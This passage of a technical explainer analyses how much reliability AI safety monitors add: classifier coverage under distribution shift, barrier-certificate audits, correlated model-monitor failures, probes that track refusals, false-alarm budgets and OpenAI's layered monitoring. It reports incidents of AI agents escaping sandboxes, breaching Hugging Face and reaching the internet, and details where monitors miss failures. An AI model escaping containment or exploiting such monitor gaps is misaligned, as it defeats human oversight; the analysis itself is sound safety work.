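For each prompt, Leong's system listed the labels that seemed plausible (harmless, harmful, both or neither) and abstained unless the list had exactly one label. *Coverage* is the share of prompts whose true label is on the list, and the target was 90%. After an alarm, the system tried to restore coverage by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new prompts. The table gives the results when the new prompts were paraphrased harmful requests.

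| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After the change | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Adaptation failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. It helped DeBERTa, a small classifier that Leong had fine-tuned, but the gain was only two percentage points on prompts with adversarial additions.

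The cause was the same geometry that produced the errors in Frank's probes. To measure resemblance, the system trained a small linear classifier to distinguish 300 old prompts from the new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. With so many dimensions, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so the system treated every old prompt as unlike the new ones and gave them all the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had almost no effect. Leong confirmed part of this explanation by splitting unchanged traffic at random. For Text-Moderation, the linear classifier still told the two halves apart 94% of the time on its training data, but its AUROC on other data was 0.53, close to guessing.

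Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers beforehand raised coverage on a collection of real jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's adaptation failed again, and with 128, both models' adaptations failed. Leong did not measure whether the repair also restores coverage on the paraphrased prompts.

Even the successful results carry no guarantee. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so some of the lost coverage may have come from the change of label and not from the paraphrasing. Coverage also counts a list with both labels as correct, so a system could reach 100% by never making a decision. Leong did not measure how often the adapted system abstained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also warns that calibration does not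 turn an empirical threshold into a formal guarantee.

### Auditing a learned barrier certificate

The oscillator's danger value is an example of a *barrier certificate* for a system with random disturbances. The safety filter's barrier function measured a margin that shrank towards zero near danger, but this one, B, rises towards 1. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every state outside the safe set.
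3. From any safe state, the average value of B after one step is no higher than its current value.

Together, these conditions ensure that the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value. If B starts at 0.05, its average across runs never exceeds 0.05. B reaches at least 1 when the machine leaves the safe set, so this can happen in at most 5% of runs.

When B is a neural network, developers can build in the first two conditions by restricting its output. The third condition may fail because the training data were incomplete or because the machine has since changed. Cao and colleagues test this condition while the machine runs, without needing a model of how the machine moves.

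Their test resembles a series of bets that B will rise. The monitor starts with evidence M₀ = 1 and updates it after each step:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ × (B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ))).

The size of the bet, λₜ, depends only on earlier steps. It is zero when B has recently been falling. It is never more than 1/B(xₜ), so the evidence can't become negative. If λ stays at 5 while B rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and then falls to 0.11, the evidence grows by 10% and then shrinks by 5%.

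If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no betting rule can make the evidence grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Suppose this happens with probability q. If we stopped each run at its first alarm, the evidence would be at least 20 in a fraction q of runs, so it would average at least 20q. Since the average can't exceed the starting value of 1, q is at most 1/20.

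This bound holds however often the operator checks the evidence and whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary 5% test doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. But the bound applies to each run separately, so a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could average up to 50 false alarms a day even with a valid certificate.

An alarm is evidence against the certificate. It doesn't predict an accident, and an accident can happen without one. If B rises steadily from 0.1 to 1, the cap on bets limits the evidence to tenfold growth at most, so with a threshold of 20 the machine could reach the edge of the safe set before any alarm. B might also repeatedly rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and fall back. If the monitor bets only on the rises, five of them could multiply the evidence by up to 32 and raise an alarm, even though the machine never came near the edge. That alarm would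 be justified, because predictable rises contradict the third condition.

Cao and colleagues first checked the test on two simulated systems with certificates they had proved valid, running each system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 5%, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. They then tested two invalid certificates, one that an added disturbance had made invalid and the learned certificate for the oscillator. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states for the first and 79% for the second. With a simpler version of the test that always placed the largest permitted bet, these figures were only 18% and 24%.

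In a million runs with the added disturbance, about 47% raised an alarm and none left the safe set. The oscillator, by contrast, left the safe set in 42.9% of runs. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than half of the exits still happened.

The researchers also simulated a robot arm controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace.

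| Result in 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of these runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. In some runs that ended outside despite the monitor, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

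For this test, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run because missing an exit has serious consequences. This raises the bound on false alarms from 10% with a constant threshold to about 27%. With the constant threshold, 40 runs left the workspace despite the stop. Neither setting produced an alarm in 30 runs without faults, but by the sampling bound, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

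They also used the recorded runs to make repairs. After they corrected the robot's commands, only one of the 180 runs left the workspace and 101 completed the task. On the two simulated systems, they eliminated the alarms by retraining the certificate and, for the oscillator, the controller as well. The absence of alarms is weaker evidence than a proof, because the audit tests the certificate only in the states the machine visits.

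## How much reliability a monitor adds

An operator who has audited a monitor still needs to know how much less harm gets through with it than without it. Harm gets through only if the protected model fails and the monitor then misses the failure, so

P(harm passes) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model failed).

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1 in every 1,000 requests. A monitor that misses 5% of those answers lets a harmful answer through on 1 request in 20,000, while a monitor that misses 40% does so on 1 in 2,500.

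A monitor with an overall miss rate of 5% can produce either result. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the model refuses 900 of them and answers 100, and the monitor misses 50 of the 1,000.

| What the model does | Harmful requests | Missed, if misses are spread evenly | Missed, if they cluster on the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 900 | 45 | 10 |
| Answers | 100 | 5 | 40 |
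| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

A miss does no harm if the model refuses anyway, so only the second row matters. An operator can't work out which column applies from the model's failure rate and the monitor's overall miss rate. All 50 misses could fall among the 100 answered requests, in which case 1 request in 2,000 would end in harm. To find out which column applies, the operator has to collect the model's actual failures and run the monitor on them.

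The model's failure rate is uncertain too, because developers measure it in tests that only approximate real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test checks for. These models heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so a test can overstate a model's failures as well as understate them.

### Why errors coincide

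A model and a monitor can fail together even if separate teams built them, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are obvious, and the model and the monitor each fail on 1% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each fails on half of those. Within each group, the failures are independent. Each then has an overall failure rate of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%,

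and both fail on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 2.5%.

Multiplying the two overall rates would give 0.35%, about a seventh of the true figure. The monitor misses 43% of the model's failures because most of them involve disguised requests. Conventional software has the same problem. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treat it as well known that one cannot assume two software channels fail independently.

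Shared training data adds to the overlap in errors. If neither the model nor the monitor learned from examples of fraud written as a polite payment reminder, both may miss it. A guard model fine-tuned from a copy of the protected model starts with the same gaps. A probe depends even more closely on the protected model because it reads that model's activations. Anthropic found that the errors of its probe and its external classifier were less similar than those of two external classifiers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the probe's errors coincide with the protected model's.

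Finally, the model and the monitor often have the same information. Every component that reads only the text may accept a forged invoice if it matches a genuine order. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the text, so they can't contain information about the request that the text lacks. A probe may make the information in the text easier to use, but calling the supplier would add new information.

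### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A monitor's flags can overlap heavily with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites a September 2026 study by Karne in which guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

An October 2026 study treats a model's refusal as a detector of harm and compares it with other detectors. The researchers tested 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones. Each prompt had been reworded to make it misleading, for example by giving a harmful request a respectable purpose or putting violent words in a harmless one.

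To make the comparison fair, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians across the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
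| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

*Latent Guard* is a monitor that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful examples or for harmless ones. It did much better when it read the activations just before the reply than at the end of the request, although the few tokens in between only mark where the model's turn begins. The median gain over refusal within individual models was 7 percentage points, less than the 12 the table suggests.

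Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. The formula gives an approximate rate of joint failure from these medians. The model answered 68% of the harmful prompts and the monitor missed 82% of those, so about 56% of all harmful prompts got past both. If the monitor's misses had been unrelated to the model's decisions, it would have missed 56% of the answered prompts, and only about 38% of all harmful prompts would have got past both.

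Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the answered prompts, about the same share, although it doesn't read the protected model's activations. A monitor can therefore fail on the same inputs as the model it protects, even when the two don't share a network.

Mishra and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so these figures don't measure how often harm occurred. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. The monitor's miss rate on the model's real failures could be higher or lower than 82%.

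They also tested whether a probe detects harm or only the model's intention to refuse. For two models, A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. On these prompts, they computed the AUROC of A's probe for separating the prompts A refused from those A answered. They did the same for B, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If both probes measured only how harmful a prompt is, they would rank the prompts identically. An AUROC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, since B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, and the result would be 0. If each probe follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs are above 0.5 and the result is positive.

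Mishra and colleagues tried 38 combinations of probe design, training set and position. Probes that scored at least 0.25 on this test caught 4 to 10 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. Probes that scored 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more, and none scored in between. The probes that caught more were therefore largely detecting the model's own decision about whether to refuse, before it answered. Such a probe can catch a request that the model nearly refused, but not one that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

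Harmful requests with a persuasive justification show the problem most clearly. Mishra and colleagues found that, of 750 such prompts, three of the models answered 366, 411 and 568 that Latent Guard, at both positions, and Llama Guard 3 all let pass. Using three monitors instead of one therefore still let through roughly half to three-quarters of these prompts.

A monitor can be useful even if it performs worse than the model's own refusals, because operators normally use both. It has to catch some of the harmful requests the model answers without adding too many false alarms. Together, the two would block between 4.5% and 9% of these unusually difficult harmless prompts, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

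The study covers only simple probes that read one position of the user's prompt. Production probes that follow the answer as the model writes it, or combine scores from many tokens, may do better. The title's claim also does not extend to monitors outside the model. Llama Guard 3 caught a median of 7 points more than refusal did, although its training data may have included some of the public prompts.

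### A monitor that may be perfect

In one special case, engineers can limit joint failure without measuring how errors overlap. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A that probably contains faults and a channel B so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. They begin with systems in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state. In that case,

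P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay an account that isn't on the supplier list in 1 of every 1,000 payments, and a rule blocks such payments. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that the rule contains a flaw. If the rule is perfect, no such payment gets through. If it is flawed, they assume the worst, that it fails every time the agent does. The bound is therefore

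0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,000.

The argument works because whether the rule is flawed doesn't depend on the invoice. A difficult invoice can make the agent and the rule fail together, but it can't make the rule more likely to have had a flaw already. The 2% is the engineers' estimate of the chance that the rule is flawed, not the share of bad payments it allows. The real system lets through either no bad payments or up to 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 50,000 is an average over the two possibilities.

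The bound assumes that the engineers know both probabilities. If they only have estimates, and one mistake could make both too low, multiplying the estimates is too optimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the engineers have misunderstood how account numbers work. If they have understood correctly, the agent fails in 0.02% of payments and the rule has a 0.4% chance of a flaw. If they have misunderstood, the figures are 0.18% and 3.6%. The averages are still 0.1% and 2%, which multiply to 1 in 50,000, but averaging the two products gives a bound of about 1 in 30,000.

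In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation, however long people use it. He judges failure against the critical claims in the system's safety case, because a written specification may be wrong.

A learned monitor with known errors is certainly imperfect, so the second factor is 1 and the bound is the model's own failure rate. Reducing the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 0.1% doesn't change the bound. Zhao and colleagues also study a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that misses one harmful request in 20 hardly fits that description. The monitor may still add reliability, but this argument can't establish how much, so the operator has to measure how often the monitor misses the model's failures.

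Missing nothing in a test doesn't make a learned monitor a good candidate either, because the test can only give a statistical upper bound on the miss rate and can't show that the rate is zero.

### How many alarms prevent harm

When harmful requests are rare, most alarms are false, and even a correct alarm prevents no harm if the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor misses 5% of the harmful requests and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The table splits the harmful requests in the same proportions as the earlier example with clustered misses.

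| Requests | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the model refuses | 90 | 89 |
| Harmful, and the model answers | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 5,000 |

Of about 5,095 alarms, 95 (1.9%) are correct. The model would have answered only six of those 95 requests, so roughly one alarm in 850 prevents harm. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 50 times lower.

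A second monitor can remove many of the first monitor's false alarms, but the two may make some of the same errors. Suppose the second monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests, but 20% of the 5,000 harmless requests that the first monitor flagged. Then 1,000 false alarms remain, rather than the 50 expected from the 1% rate.

The number of alarms also depends on how often a monitor makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers industrial plants where a detector checks the process every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then causes about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% causes about 29.

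An agent also gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a false-positive rate of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and a 64% chance over 20. At 0.05% per check, a task with 200 checks has a 9.5% chance. The chance is lower if the checks tend to go wrong together, but a false-positive rate measured on single checks isn't enough to work out how much lower.

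Gao tested this problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agent attempted each case ten times. Before the agent's next action, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instructions. Gao set the thresholds using 100 separate cases. In the table, a case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor, and as a catch if any unsafe attempt did. There were 75 cases with safe attempts and 38 with unsafe ones, including some with both.

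| What the monitor reads | Cases caught, threshold set for 5% | False-positive rate, threshold set for 10% | Cases caught, threshold set for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible history and a larger model's forecasts | 2 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 2 of 38 | 18.7% | 20 of 38 |
| Both of the above | 1 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 |

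The monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught nothing at the stricter threshold. At the looser threshold, the other three monitors had almost twice the intended false-positive rate. Gao calculates that the last-token monitor would have only about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. So a threshold can fail on new tasks as well as after a model update.

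Setting a threshold that reliably keeps the false-positive rate low also takes many examples. By the same calculation as the sampling bound on miss rates, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and about 6,000 for a rate of 0.05%. On another benchmark, only 23 such cases were available, so the method set no threshold.

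On two other datasets, adding activations to text-based information raised the share of cases caught at the 5% threshold, from 38% to 64% on one and from 61% to 72% on the other. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors always fail. The AgentDojo test covered one agent model and one kind of attack, and it had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao's planned minimum.

### OpenAI's case for several layers

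In November 2026, OpenAI argued for *defence in depth*, combining several safeguards so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. During training, while OpenAI is still unsure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, which restrict what the model can reach. After release, the model's own alignment and other system controls become more important.

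Two different kinds of safeguard, such as a sandbox and a monitor, should fail together less often than two monitors that read the same text. A misconfigured network can let a model out of its sandbox without making the monitor any worse at recognising what the model does next. But the failures may still be related, because a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding detection.

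Adding layers helps prevent harm if any one of them can stop it. OpenAI's monitoring system is instead a cascade, in which any stage can drop a real incident. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), probes screen the activity first, a reviewer model reads what they flag, an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases, and for sensitive work an automated investigation also checks network records. If each of the four stages forwarded 95% of the real incidents it received, only 81% of real incidents would reach people.

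OpenAI takes some precautions against this. It sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the reviewer finds three incidents in that sample, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity, plus any that the reviewer also misses. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

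OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from two incidents. In July 2026, its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. The replay suggests people would have had time to intervene, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

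A monitor's miss rate doesn't include failures that occur where the monitor isn't running. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour, for example, weren't running during the evaluations in which the July incident began. If a monitor runs where 90% of failures occur and misses 5% of those, it misses 14.5% of all failures (10% + 0.9 × 5%). Extending it to the remaining activity would help more than making it perfect where it already runs.

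The second incident is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitors were a second layer that limited the incident after the first layer failed, but the model had already reached the internet. One success can't establish a miss rate, because an escape that no monitor noticed might not appear in the record.

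The reliability a monitor adds also depends on what happens after an alarm. In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause the affected activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Chinese news report IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even a fast stop can't prevent damage done before the order. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

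The two academic studies report error rates on defined sets of cases, so other researchers can check the methods, but they test fairly simple monitors on open models. OpenAI describes a much more extensive system in real use, but its published account doesn't include the rate at which the layers fail together. The studies show that an operator can't calculate that rate by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, but they don't show that the failures of a sandbox and a monitor would overlap as much as those of a model's refusals and a probe.

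OpenAI could measure this overlap, because it already has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop 20 of 200 staged attacks, and the monitor, tested on the recorded behaviour from all 200, misses 10. If the failures were independent, about one attack would get past both. If eight got past both, the monitor would have missed 40% of the attacks that the sandbox failed to stop, compared with 5% of all attacks.
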